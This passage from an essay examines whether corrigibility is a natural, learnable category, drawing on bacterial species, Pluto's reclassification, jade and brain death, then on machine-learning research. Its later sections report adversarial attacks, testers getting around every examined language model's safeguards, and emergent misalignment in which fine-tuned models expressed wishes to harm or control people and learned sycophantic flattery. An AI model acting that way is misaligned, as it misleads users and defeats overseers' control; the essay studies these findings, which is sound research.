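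They also showed that the 0.2% figure is weak evidence. In any large family tree, most pairs are distant relatives, so few comparisons can fall just below 95% even if diversity is continuous. In their simulation, only 0.11% of comparisons fell in the supposed gap. When they applied the 95% rule to 3,000 genomes chosen for maximum diversity, they identified only 73.4% of the matches that belonged to one named species.

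Rodriguez-R, Jain and colleagues (2021) replied to the critique with evidence that doesn't depend on which bacteria people choose to grow. Researchers can sequence all the DNA in a sample of seawater or soil and compare the fragments with a known genome. Most related fragments match the genome either very closely or much less well, and relatively few are between 85% and 95% identical to it. Rodriguez-R and colleagues also suspect that wrongly named genomes account for some of the diversity within species that Murray's team found.

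The simulation shows that biased sampling could create a gap, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove there is no real one. The evidence from seawater and soil makes biased sampling less likely to explain the whole pattern, though a cluster in one habitat may still merge with its relatives elsewhere. The two sides also agree on more than their titles suggest. Rodriguez-R and colleagues accept that intermediate bacteria exist but say they are rare. They don't treat 95% as an exact limit, because the boundary is around 90–92% in some marine groups, while genomes of the anthrax bacterium are more than 99% alike. Murray and colleagues allow that individual species may form clusters, but deny that one boundary applies to all of them. Findings about some members of a cluster can apply to others in it even if the next cluster has a different boundary.

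Researchers have since found more gaps within species. *An ANI gap within bacterial species* (2023) reports one at 99.2–99.8%, with a few exceptions. *Sequence‐discrete species for prokaryotes and other microbes* (2023) reports that in *E. coli* the gap near 99.5% is about as pronounced as another at 97–98%, which separates well-known subgroups. If there are gaps at several levels, microbiologists have to choose which one to call the edge of a species, even if they didn't invent any of the gaps.

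### Does a natural kind need a mechanism?

Boyd's critics say something similar happens with his mechanisms. Two herds of horses on different continents might be two species if interbreeding holds a species together, but they are one if common descent is enough. The philosopher Carl Craver argued in 2009 that people's interests help determine which mechanisms count as the same and where a mechanism ends. The mechanisms were meant to settle which things belong together, but we may have to decide some of that before we can identify the mechanisms.

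There also seem to be natural kinds that no mechanism holds together. Every electron has the same mass, charge and spin, but physicists know of no process that keeps these properties together. In *Natural kindness*, Slater (2015) questions whether a mechanism is either sufficient or necessary for a natural kind. He proposes *stable property clusters* instead, in which the properties stay together reliably enough that anyone who finds some of them can expect the rest. On his account, a mechanism may explain this stability, but a kind doesn't need one.

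This version would be easier to test on AI systems, because researchers wouldn't first have to find out what causes the behaviour. They could check whether systems that accept shutdown also tend to report a broken shutdown button and avoid misleading their principals. Corrigibility would look like a stable cluster if these behaviours occurred together across many systems and situations, and more like a list if they varied independently. But behaviours that reliably occur together in ordinary conditions might stop doing so under new kinds of training, and researchers who didn't know the mechanism would have less warning.

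Magnus relaxes the requirements further. He counts a category as a natural kind for a field of study if the field can't succeed at both prediction and explanation without it, even if the category's members don't closely resemble one another. This helps with some species of deep-sea anglerfish, in which the male is a tiny fraction of the female's size and lives attached to her body. A list of shared features describes such a species badly, but biologists could hardly explain the fish without treating male and female as one kind. The account is harder to apply to corrigibility, because nobody can yet say which categories a successful science of AI behaviour will need.

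### Whether people always choose the edges

Strong conventionalists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, reject natural kinds altogether. They hold that scientists construct all their categories and that the world has no divisions for them to discover. John Dupré takes a more moderate view, accepting that many groupings are real but denying that any one of them is uniquely correct. Gardeners call calla lilies and canna lilies "lilies", while botanists put neither in the genus *Lilium*, and he considers both ways of sorting legitimate for their purposes.

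In *Natural Kinds*, Hacking (2007) argued that philosophers had produced so many incompatible theories of natural kinds that the term no longer picked out anything useful, even loosely. Yet he also held that "some classifications are more natural than others". That is enough to ask whether corrigibility is more natural than rival targets, even if nothing counts as a natural kind.

People choose more of the boundaries between kinds than Ellis allowed, including some sharp ones. Chlorine-36 and argon-36 have the same mass number but different numbers of protons, and chemists put them in different elements because they sort atoms by protons. They could have sorted by mass number, which is just as exact, but the number of protons is a much better guide to how an atom reacts, and that fact doesn't depend on what chemists choose.

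With species, the facts often leave a wider range of reasonable choices, and someone may still have to choose. Roux and colleagues advise conservationists to be ready to decide without well-defined species boundaries. An agency deciding whether to protect a half-separated population can't wait for the separation to finish. It can base its decision on which genes still pass between the two groups, how the animals live and what would be lost if they died out, even if this doesn't establish where the species ends.

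## What planets, jade and death show about hard cases that change a concept

A conservation agency can protect a half-separated population without changing what "species" means. Other hard cases lead people to redefine a word or decide that it covered two things all along. These cases look like better evidence that corrigibility is not a simple, natural concept, because a concept that one hard case can split may never have been a single concept.

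### How Eris forced a definition of "planet"

Astronomers had faced this problem before. *What is a Planet?* (Soter, 2006) reports that they welcomed Ceres as a missing planet between Mars and Jupiter when Giuseppe Piazzi discovered it in 1801. By 1807 they had found three more bodies in the same region, and for decades textbooks listed all four as planets. By 1851 the number of known bodies had risen to 15, and astronomers began to number them separately as asteroids.

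Pluto's history was similar but slower. For six decades after its discovery in 1930, it was a lone oddity at the edge of the Solar System. From 1992 onwards, astronomers found many other icy bodies beyond Neptune, in the Kuiper Belt. One of these, Eris, which they discovered in 2005, is more massive than Pluto. Pearson (2026) explains in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn't* that anyone who called Pluto a planet now had to say why Eris wasn't one, and where the list would end.

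The immediate problem was that the International Astronomical Union's (IAU) committee for small bodies couldn't name Eris until somebody decided whether it was a planet. In August 2006, the IAU voted to define a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Down To Earth's *20 years of being an outcast* (2026) reports that only 424 members voted on the definition. A second vote, 237 to 157, made Pluto a dwarf planet. Metzger, Grundy and colleagues (2021), in *Moons Are Planets*, argue that the IAU should have changed its naming procedure instead, because scientists should never settle a classification by voting.

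### The gap between Mars and Ceres

The last two conditions are both vague. No planet clears its orbit completely, because asteroids and comets keep entering it, and the IAU didn't specify how clear an orbit must be. It also didn't specify how round a planet must be, and astronomers still have no agreed standard for roundness, according to *The Minimum Mass of Planets, Dwarf Planets, and Planetary-scale Satellites* (2025).

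For orbits, the vagueness turns out to matter very little. Soter divided each body's mass $M$ by the total mass $m$ of everything else in its orbital zone, to get $\mu = M/m$. Margot (2015), in *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets*, proposed a measure that doesn't require a census of the neighbours. He calculated the smallest mass that could clear a body's zone within the lifetime of its star, then divided the body's actual mass by that. For bodies orbiting the Sun, with a lifetime of 10 billion years, this comes to

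$$\Pi = \frac{807\,m}{a^{9/8}}$$

Here $m$ is the body's mass in Earth masses and $a$ is its average distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance. A body passes if $\Pi$ is at least 1. Pluto has a mass of 0.0022 and a distance of about 39.5, so its score is about 0.028. It would need to be about 35 times as massive to pass.

| Body | Soter's $\mu$ | Margot's $\Pi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1,700,000 | 810 |
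| Neptune | 24,000 | 300 |
| Mars | 5,100 | 54 |
| Ceres | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Eris | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Pluto | 0.07 | 0.028 |

Mars has the lowest score of the eight planets on both measures, but its score is still more than a thousand times that of Ceres. Soter puts his cutoff at 100 but says anything from about 10 to 1,000 would work. Margot found that giving a body only a tenth of the time to clear its orbit would raise the required mass about sixfold without reclassifying anything.

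We can easily imagine bodies that fall in the gap. An Earth-mass body 400 times as far from the Sun as Earth is would score about 0.95, so a slightly more generous time limit would make it a planet. Mars would score about 0.75 if it were as far out as Eris. The border is therefore vague, though almost no known bodies lie near it. Every planet around another star that Margot could classify also passed the test, but he warns that this may be because our telescopes miss the ones that would fail.

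Roundness has no such gap. Soter points out that the asteroid Vesta, 538 km across, is clearly not round, while Saturn's icy moon Mimas looks round at 395 km. So the 2006 definition has one condition with a wide natural gap and another whose cutoff somebody would have to choose.

### Categories as clusters

The LessWrong post *Fuzzy Boundaries, Real Concepts* uses planets to make its case in a dialogue. Betsy, who speaks for the author, says that each of the eight planets has more than 99.98% of the mass in its orbit, while Pluto has 7%. Chris asks about an imaginary body with 99.9%, or 99%, or 90%. Since any line would be arbitrary, he concludes that there is no fact about what a planet is, and that he is as much of a planet as Mars. Betsy grants that there may be grey areas among the planets of other stars, but says that the known bodies fall into clear groups. Chris's argument is the sorites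 paradox again. The gap between the groups doesn't solve the paradox, but it does show that Chris can't get from Mars to Pluto in small steps using real examples.

The post draws on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, which treats every object as a point in a space with one dimension for each property. A category word picks out a cluster of points in this space. Penguins are some distance from robins, for example, but much closer to them than Abraham Lincoln is. Like Wittgenstein's games, the members of a cluster may have no defining feature, so a definition can only direct the listener to roughly the right region. "Feathered flying things" does this for birds, and Yudkowsky thinks that someone who objects that penguins don't fly may just be nitpicking. On this view, the imaginary bodies between Pluto and Mars would count against "planet" only if astronomers started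 finding lots of them.

A commenter on the post objected that the choice of properties is arbitrary, even if the objects cluster well once the properties are chosen. This is a good objection, and astronomers' own results illustrate it. In *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets*, Margot, Gladman and Yang (2024) ran a clustering algorithm, which groups objects without examples of correct answers, on the largest bodies in the Solar System. When they gave it only the size of each body's orbit, it separated moons from everything that orbits the Sun. When they gave it the masses of the 18 largest bodies orbiting the Sun, two groups fitted about as well as three, and the third group came from splitting the giant planets from the rocky ones. When they gave it $\Pi$, it found two groups, with the eight planets in one of them. The algorithm determined the groups from the data, but the results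 depended on which properties people had chosen to measure.

The choice of $\Pi$ is reasonable because a body that dominates its orbit has swept up or scattered most of the material there, and this affects everything that later happens to the body. Margot and colleagues admit that they are generalising from a single planetary system, which may be unusually orderly.

### The geologists' planet

Many planetary scientists would rather define planets by different properties. Metzger and colleagues define them by geological complexity, whatever the body orbits, so large moons count. They argue that scientists used this concept from the Copernican Revolution until the 1920s, and that planetary scientists still use it in practice. David Grinspoon, of the Planetary Science Institute, also wants a definition based on a body's intrinsic properties. According to BGR's *NASA Chief Jared Isaacman Is Fighting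 To Make Pluto A Planet Again* (2026), a December 2025 study counts 150 planets under a geological definition.

Margot and colleagues reply that moons owe some of their geology to what they orbit. Io, for example, has volcanoes because it orbits Jupiter. Soter adds that we already name things by where they are, since a meteoroid becomes a meteorite when it lands. But Basri and Brown (2006), in *Planetesimals To Brown Dwarfs*, note that orbital definitions have awkward cases of their own, such as planets that have been thrown out of their systems.

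Astronomers and others have argued for twenty years about whether Pluto is a planet. Wall (2026) reports in *NASA chief Jared Isaacman says he's fighting for Pluto* that NASA is preparing papers to reopen the question. Mike Brown, who discovered Eris, replies in *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn't a planet* (2026) that a reversal would come more from nostalgia than from science.

Pluto is far from the line on each side's main criterion. It fails the orbital test by a factor of 35, and it is plainly round, with glaciers and mountains. The two sides disagree about which properties the word "planet" should follow, now that they know of bodies that have some and not others. Neither better measurements nor a more precise phrase than "cleared the neighbourhood" would settle that. Both concepts are useful, the orbital one for explaining how a planetary system formed and the one based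 on roundness for explaining what its worlds are like. Magnus makes the general point with a pig, which can be described as made of cells or of molecules, with neither description more natural than the other.

### Jade and its two minerals

The hard case of jade showed that one name covered two different materials. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium, and nephrite is a silicate of calcium, magnesium and iron. Hilary Putnam made the example famous in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), where he argued that a word such as "water" refers to whatever has the same hidden structure as the samples we learned it from. On this account, a liquid on another planet that looked and tasted like water but wasn't H₂O would not be water, even if nobody could tell the difference. Jade complicated the account because its samples had two structures. According to Putnam, the Chinese didn't recognise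 a difference, and the word applied to both.

Joseph LaPorte corrected the history in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004). Chinese craftsmen had carved nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite began to arrive in quantity from Burma in the late eighteenth century. They could see that it was different and called it *feicui*, after the kingfisher. The scholar Ji Yun recalled in the 1790s that people hadn't regarded it as real jade in his youth, though by the time he wrote it cost far more than nephrite. Speakers eventually accepted jadeite as a second sort of jade, knowing that it was a new stone.

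LaPorte's history suggests that the word's past use left open whether it covered the new case, and that people then decided the question. They could reasonably have decided the other way. This is open texture, as in Sainsbury's strawberry example, except that here the new case actually occurred. If Putnam had been right, chemists would instead have discovered what the word had always covered.

"Jade" is a reasonably natural category for carving but a poor one for mineralogy. Jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals called jade, both consist of tightly interlocked crystals that make them hard to break, so a carver who works with one learns something useful about the other. But jadeite is about a tenth denser than nephrite and has a different crystal structure, so a mineralogist who studies one learns little about the other.

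Jade also has very few hard cases today, even though the word covers two different materials. A nephrite bowl and a jadeite bangle are both clear examples of jade, and a laboratory can tell which is which. So whether a concept has hard cases doesn't show whether it is unified.

### Death after the ventilator

For most of history, nobody had to choose between a stopped heart and a dead brain as the mark of death, because each led to the other within minutes. The brainstem drives breathing, the heart needs the oxygen that breathing supplies, and the brain needs the blood that the heart pumps.

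Mechanical ventilators broke this circle in the 1950s by breathing for patients whose brains had stopped working. The heart generates its own rhythm, so it could go on beating. In 1959 the French doctors Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described 23 patients in this state, which they called *coma dépassé*, or "beyond coma".

In 1968 a Harvard committee under the anaesthetist Henry Beecher proposed to count such patients as dead. Its criteria were:

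- no response, even to intensely painful stimuli
- no movement, and no attempt to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator
- no reflexes
- a flat electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, as confirmation

Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out very low body temperature and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs. The committee wanted the change because keeping the machines running put a heavy burden on patients, families and hospitals, and because the old criteria caused controversy over organs for transplant. These are good reasons for having a rule, but they don't show that the patients are dead rather than merely past recovery.

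A better argument came with the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1980 model law for American states. Under the Act, a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. A presidential commission endorsed it in 1981, arguing that these are two ways of detecting one event, in which the body stops working as an integrated whole. If that were right, the ventilator would have made death harder to detect without splitting it into two kinds of event.

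The neurologist Alan Shewmon challenged this in 1998. He collected about 175 cases in which the body of a patient diagnosed as brain-dead had survived for at least a week, in one case for more than 14 years. Such bodies can heal wounds, fight infections and, in children, grow, so it is hard to say that nothing integrates them. His evidence doesn't prove that these patients are alive, since one might hold that a person dies when they lose the capacity for consciousness, but that is a different account of death from the commission's.

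The Act also doesn't fully match medical practice. Doctors test for consciousness, brainstem reflexes and breathing, but the brains of some patients who show none of these still release a hormone that regulates the body's water. The Act, read literally, doesn't count these patients as dead. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafted the Act, set up a committee in 2021 to revise it. Members disagreed about which brain functions should matter, whether families could object to the tests, and whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent", which would cover a heart that doctors could restart but won't. In September 2023 the committee paused its work without agreement.

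The disagreement has had practical consequences. Doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead by brain criteria in December 2013. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where people can legally refuse those criteria on religious grounds, and her heart kept beating until June 2018.

None of this made the old cases unclear. A person whose heart stopped yesterday is dead by every proposed standard. But the old cases can't settle whether a ventilated patient whose brain has stopped working is dead, because in all of them the heart, lungs and brain had stopped together.

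### Five tests for hard cases

These examples suggest five questions to ask before treating hard cases as evidence that a concept lacks unity.

Hard cases are weak evidence against a concept's unity when they differ only in degree, because one quantity still ranks all the candidates. An Earth-mass body at the edge of the Solar System is a case of this kind, and so is a heart that stopped two minutes ago. Other hard cases meet one part of the concept and fail another. Pluto resembles a planet in its geology but not in its orbit, the first jadeite had the appearance and toughness of jade but a different composition, and a patient on a ventilator can have a beating heart after the brain has stopped working. In each of these cases, we have to ask whether the word stood for one thing or two.

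The three concepts differ in how strongly a common cause joins their components. For planets, the link runs in one direction only. Margot estimates that any body able to clear its orbit will have gathered enough mass to be round, but Pluto became round without clearing its orbit. No such link joins jadeite and nephrite, since the process that forms one mineral in a rock gives no reason to expect the other. For death, the link was very strong, but only while nobody could replace one of the organs.

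We can test a concept by checking whether it still supports the same predictions when we make it sharper. Each sharper definition of "planet" keeps some of them, either about orbits or about surfaces. The choice between orbital definitions matters much less. UBC Science's *What exactly is a planet?* describes a simpler proposal from Margot and colleagues, which replaces orbit-clearing with a minimum mass of 10²³ kg and selects the same eight bodies around the Sun. A mineralogist who narrows "jade" to nephrite loses almost nothing and predicts better, which is a strong sign that the broad category contained two kinds. Before ventilators, doctors could predict everything that mattered from either criterion of death. Now they can predict from the brain criterion that the patient won't wake or breathe unaided, but not that the body will soon decay.

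The share of real cases that are unclear differs between planets, jade and death. Of the 18 largest bodies that orbit the Sun, none falls between Ceres and Mars on Margot's measure, although the two rival concepts still classify Pluto and its neighbours differently. For jade, the share is tiny. For death, it depends on the setting. Brain death accounts for about 2% of deaths in American hospitals, but Matthew Kirschen and colleagues found in 2019 that it accounted for about a fifth of deaths in children's intensive care. Both figures are upper limits on the share of unclear cases, since most doctors regard these patients as clearly dead.

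New conditions can increase the share of cases that are hard to classify. Better telescopes could find bodies that fall between planets and lesser bodies, though they haven't yet. Trade with Burma created many hard cases for jade until people settled how to use the word. For death, the share rose from almost nothing when ventilators arrived, and it could rise again. In 2019 a team at Yale restored some cellular activity, but no sign of consciousness, in pigs' brains four hours after slaughter. What counts as irreversible may therefore depend on the equipment available.

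The answers don't all matter equally. A concept can still pick out a natural kind if its components sometimes occur separately, as with species, provided something usually keeps them together. "Jade" does worst because it fails the second and third tests even among its clear cases. "Death" is the more worrying example for anyone who has to choose a concept now and rely on it later. A doctor who counted the hard cases in 1940 would have found hardly any and learned nothing about the effect ventilators would have. To foresee the problem, he would have had to ask why the heart, lungs and brain always stopped together, and whether anyone might one day build a machine that kept one of them going.

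## What trained neural networks learn about fuzzy categories

Most of the evidence so far about learning fuzzy categories comes from people, who start with colour vision and years of ordinary experience. Anyone training an AI to be corrigible needs to know whether a neural network can learn such a category from labelled examples. Mathematics gives good reason to think that a fuzzy border need not prevent this, as long as the network is later used on the same sort of cases it was trained on.

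### What a mistake at the border costs

Let $\eta(x)$ be the share of people who would apply a label to case $x$. A network that applies the label agrees with a share $\eta(x)$ of them, and one that withholds it agrees with $1-\eta(x)$. Siding with the minority costs the difference:

$$|\eta(x) - (1-\eta(x))| = |2\eta(x) - 1|$$

If 90 people in 100 call one of Labov's vessels a cup and the other 10 call it a bowl, a network that calls it a bowl agrees with 10% of people instead of 90%, a loss of 80 percentage points. When people split evenly between the two words, the network agrees with half of them whichever word it picks.

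Learners make many of their mistakes on cases where people are nearly evenly split. It takes about 10,000 votes to tell a 51-to-49 split from an even one with much confidence, while a dozen votes are nearly always enough to identify the majority in a 90-to-10 split. But a learner that picks the minority answer in a 51-to-49 split agrees with only 2 percentage points fewer people than one that picks the majority answer.

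The total cost depends on how many cases lie near an even split. The statistician Alexandre Tsybakov proposed a condition that limits this number, which Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, state as follows:

$$P\big(0 < |\eta(X) - \tfrac{1}{2}| \le t\big) \le C\,t^{\alpha} \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

Here $X$ is a randomly chosen case and $C$ is a constant. The larger $\alpha$ is, the faster cases become rare as they approach an even split. A mistake on a case within $t$ of an even split adds at most $2t$ to the expected error on that case. At most a fraction $Ct^{\alpha}$ of cases are that close, so together these mistakes add at most $2Ct^{1+\alpha}$ to the overall expected error. If $C = 1$ and $t = 0.1$, this bound is 0.02 when $\alpha = 1$ and 0.002 when $\alpha = 2$.

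The condition also affects how quickly a learner improves. Suppose it has $n$ labelled examples, and let $\rho$, a number between 0 and 1, measure how complicated the boundary is. Some learning methods can then guarantee that the cost above the unavoidable minimum shrinks at least in proportion to

$$n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha+\alpha\rho)}$$

When $\alpha = 0$, which imposes no condition, the rate is $n^{-1/2}$, so the learner needs 100 times as many examples to cut the excess error tenfold. When $\alpha$ is large and $\rho$ is small, the rate approaches $n^{-1}$, and about ten times as many examples are enough.

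Learning slows when many cases are close to an even split but not exactly at it, or when the boundary has a complicated shape, which a perfectly sharp concept can also have. Disagreement among labellers doesn't slow learning by itself. If a quarter of them dissented on every case, no case would be near an even split, and the condition would hold in its strongest form. Exact ties don't count against the condition either, since both verdicts are equally accurate. So the third step of the objection fails as a universal claim about learnability, as it did for compactness.

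The result has two limits that matter for corrigibility. The first is that the formula measures only agreement with people. If informed judges split evenly over whether a draft of the manager's briefing manipulates him, the formula assigns no penalty to either label, even though the wrong one might make him lose control of the decision.

The mathematics also assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution. Suppose a network gets half the cases wrong in some region where people split 90 to 10. If that region supplies 1% of the training cases, the mistakes raise the network's error rate by $0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.004$, and nobody is likely to notice. If it supplies 40% of the cases in use, they raise the error rate by 0.16. An AI that searches over its own actions might cause such a shift itself.

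### Training on disagreement

Researchers usually train image classifiers on one official label per picture, even if people disagree about what the picture shows. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) instead trained networks on the spread of labels people gave, in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They used 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. The pictures are only 32 pixels square, so some are hard to make out. Online workers sorted 200 pictures each, with an obvious one every 20 trials to check that they were paying attention. After dropping 14 people who did badly on the obvious pictures, the researchers had 511,400 judgments, about 51 per picture, which they named CIFAR-10H.

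They then trained eight network designs on the shares, so that a picture might count as 70% cat and 30% dog, and trained the same designs on single labels for comparison. Training on the shares raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a deliberately distant test set in which zebras counted as horses and gazelles as deer. The gains were small, but the networks also became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

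Any method of softening the labels may provide some of this benefit. Peterson and colleagues compared their human labels with *mixup*, which automatically blends pairs of pictures and their labels. The human labels were better for predicting how people's votes would divide, but mixup was usually slightly better for predicting the official labels.

CIFAR-10H is also not quite a test of vagueness. Each picture shows a real cat or a real dog, and a sharper photograph would settle most of the disputes. These cases are hard because information is missing, like Williams's procrastinating, although a network can't distinguish them from vague cases using the votes alone.

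Later work on language deals with disagreements that clearer data wouldn't settle, such as whether a comment is offensive. In 2022, Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and two colleagues trained networks to predict each annotator's label separately instead of the majority label. Across seven tasks, these networks matched or beat networks trained on majority labels, and their uncertainty better predicted where annotators disagreed. The Learning with Disagreements competitions, most recently held in 2025, also test how well systems predict the spread of annotators' judgments.

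Predicting each labeller's labels separately is useful where a concept contains a conflict. If half the labellers prioritise a pun's sense over its effect and half do the opposite, the average label is 50% for every pun, and a network trained on the average learns neither rule. Trainers who asked several people to label drafts of the briefing would do well to record who gave each label.

### Errors on cases that are clear to people

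Fuzzy borders matter less to a trained network's reliability than adversarial examples, a problem unrelated to borders. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. In a famous case from 2014, researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda. The picture still looked like a panda, but the network classified it as a gibbon with more than 99% confidence.

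The attacker finds the noise by calculating which way to change each pixel to make the wrong answer more likely, then changing all the pixels a little at once. Random noise of the same strength would rarely cause the wrong answer, so a network can do very well on ordinary test pictures and still have mistakes close to nearly every one of them.

A 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggests why changes that people can't see can make a network misclassify a picture. They altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the labels made no sense, since dogs were labelled as cats and ships as frogs. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified unaltered ones far better than chance. The alterations must have contained patterns that go with cats and frogs in ordinary pictures, which networks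 use even though people don't see them.

So a network can classify almost every ordinary cat as we do without having learned our concept of a cat. It may have learned a proxy that accompanies cats in photographs. This is a more serious worry for corrigibility than the manager's briefing, because the mistakes can occur in clear cases, where people agree and the penalty for an error is close to 1. Removing every doubtful case from the training data would not help prevent them.

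Training on altered pictures helps networks resist attacks, but not enough to match people. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard attack, a record at the time, and estimated that people would reach about 90%. Peterson and colleagues also reported in 2019 that training on human disagreement made their networks more resistant to attack, though much stronger tests have appeared since then.

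The problem also occurs outside image recognition and in strong systems. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent that regularly beat KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. It won by luring KataGo into letting it surround a large ring of stones, a danger that amateurs can see coming. A follow-up study in 2024 tried three defences, and newly trained opponents got past all of them. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every language model they had examined, although some newer ones took much longer.

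### How language models group familiar things

The categories that Rosch and others studied in the 1970s are a convenient test of whether language models group things as people do. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from those experiments, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's, and examined how more than 40 models represent the same words. A model turns each word into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to divide the points into as many groups as there were human categories.

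They scored the match from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (identical groups). The models reached about 0.55 at their best layer. Size mattered little, as BERT (an older model with 340 million parameters) scored 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times larger. In one model whose training they could follow, most of the agreement appeared early.

The models did much worse on typicality. If a model represents birds as people do, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. But for most models, the rank correlation between closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2, and BERT's was 0.38.

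A low correlation here doesn't mean that the models got membership wrong, because full members of a category can differ in typicality, as the odd numbers did. Embeddings also capture only part of what a model has learned. A model whose embeddings put penguins near the centre of "bird" might still rate them as atypical birds when asked. Shani and colleagues needed access to the models' internal numbers, so they couldn't test the strongest commercial systems. Still, the result is discouraging for trainers who hoped to find hard cases of corrigibility by looking for actions far from the centre of a model's category.

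The study also found that the models' groups balanced simplicity against keeping similar things together better than human categories did. But the comparison favoured the models' groups, because the study measured similarity by distance in the model's own space, and the clustering algorithm works by making those distances small within each group. This advantage may explain why the result seems to contradict Zaslavsky's finding that human colour words are nearly optimal.

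### How far a trained trait spreads

Sorting furniture is very different from having a disposition. The closest evidence on dispositions comes from *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained it further (*fine-tuned* it) on examples of insecure code. Afterwards, when asked questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes expressed a wish to harm or control people.

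The result is alarming, but it suggests that a network may learn a broad disposition from narrow examples, which is roughly what Harms hopes will happen with corrigibility. Researchers have found mixed evidence on whether training generally favours the broad disposition over the narrow habit.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice several times, varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell. If a narrow solution were easy to find, some runs should have learned the financial advice equally well while behaving better elsewhere. None did to a meaningful extent. But this result comes from one model and one dataset, and other training methods might have found a narrow solution.

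Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) give reasons to doubt that the broad disposition is the default in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models showed emergent misalignment in both of their runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment also appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping before any statistically significant misalignment appeared still preserved at least 90% of the coding skill. A significance test can miss a small effect, but these models seem to have learned the narrow habit first. With medical data, early stopping worked less often, in 67% of cases.

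Other studies measure how far a trait spreads instead of asking only whether it does. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one topic, such as medicine, and counted unsafe answers about that topic and others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. The two rates followed nearly the same line for all the models:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

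Here $p$ is the share of unsafe answers, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope $b$ measures how strongly the trait spreads. For example, if $a = -0.5$ and $b = 0.5$, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions gives them to about 31% of repair questions, and a model with 84% unsafe answers on medicine has 50% on repairs.

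Training for longer or with different step sizes mostly moved models along the line, so it reduced the spread only by weakening what they learned about medicine. That is hard to reconcile with the early stopping result, although the two studies used different data and different measures. The choice of which layers to train did change the line. Its slope from medicine to repairs was 0.37 when only the last three layers were trained and 0.63 when only the first three were.

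Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to be sycophantic, or excessively flattering, towards people who asked legal questions. The models flattered people who asked about money or sport about as often, whichever layers the researchers trained. A network might likewise learn to please the user as a proxy for corrigibility. If that proxy spreads as easily, a test on new topics may not expose it, because corrigibility would carry over too.

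A trait also spreads more to situations that resemble the training examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close 822 questions were to the training data in the original model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, the closer questions tended to get more malicious answers. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data.

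There is also evidence against the idea that models fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code acquire one general concept of being evil. For each fine-tuned model, researchers extracted the direction in its internal space that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. In one model family, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but the similarity between the directions from medical advice and insecure code was only −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

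Similarity matters for the setting of a conversation as well as its topic. For *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, varying the instructions that came before every training example, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or a request to play a character. They trained four behaviours, including mentioning goblins. The further an instruction moved a model from its default way of responding, the more the new behaviour stayed tied to that instruction, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models they started from. Behaviours learned close to the default tended to appear regardless of the instruction.

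Most of these numbers depend on another AI model that scores the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate of misalignment changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with a different judge or threshold. Comparisons within each study are therefore more trustworthy than the rates.

The experiments suggest that a trait spreads to situations the network already represents as similar, and weakens as situations become less similar. A modest number of examples might therefore be enough to teach corrigibility if the network represents stopping when told and reporting a broken shutdown button as similar actions, but none of these experiments tested whether it does.

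### Whether different learners reach the same concepts

Some alignment researchers expect networks to represent most things much as we do, because the world makes some concepts useful to almost any learner. This is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of slides by John Wentworth, illustrates it with the example of a gas. A full description of the gas would list the position and speed of every molecule, but hardly any of that detail affects things far away. A few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, summarise nearly all the detail that does. According to the hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of this sort, and many different kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same ones.

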